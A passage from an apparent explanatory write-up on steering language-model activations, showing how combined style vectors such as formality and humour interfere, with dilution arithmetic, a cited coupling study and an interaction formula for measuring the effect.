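| Formality | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Humour | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Both | 1 | (1, 0) |

The formality vector and the humour vector each work alone, without affecting the other style. Added together, they produce formality without humour. Removing one vector's component along the other cannot help, because the two are already perpendicular. A linear layer could not behave this way, since its output for a sum of inputs always equals the sum of its outputs for each input.

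Combining any steering vectors, even perpendicular ones, creates a milder conflict because the model rescales activations to a standard size. If an activation has length 10 and a perpendicular steering vector has length 5, the vector makes up 5/√125 = 45% of the length of their sum. With four such vectors, all perpendicular to one another, each makes up 5/√200 = 35%. After rescaling, each style is therefore about a fifth weaker than it would be alone.

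The planted links between behaviours in *Behavioral Couplings* confirm that steering towards one behaviour can produce another even when their vectors are perpendicular. After the second behaviour's direction was projected out of the steering vector, that behaviour still appeared in up to 60 to 80% of answers, depending on the character.

A researcher can measure this kind of interference by generating text with neither vector, with each one alone and with both, and comparing the scores for one style:

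interaction = both − formality only − humour only + neither

In the example, the interaction for humour is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the whole effect of the humour vector. With four vectors there are 16 combinations to test, and testing each vector alone is not enough.
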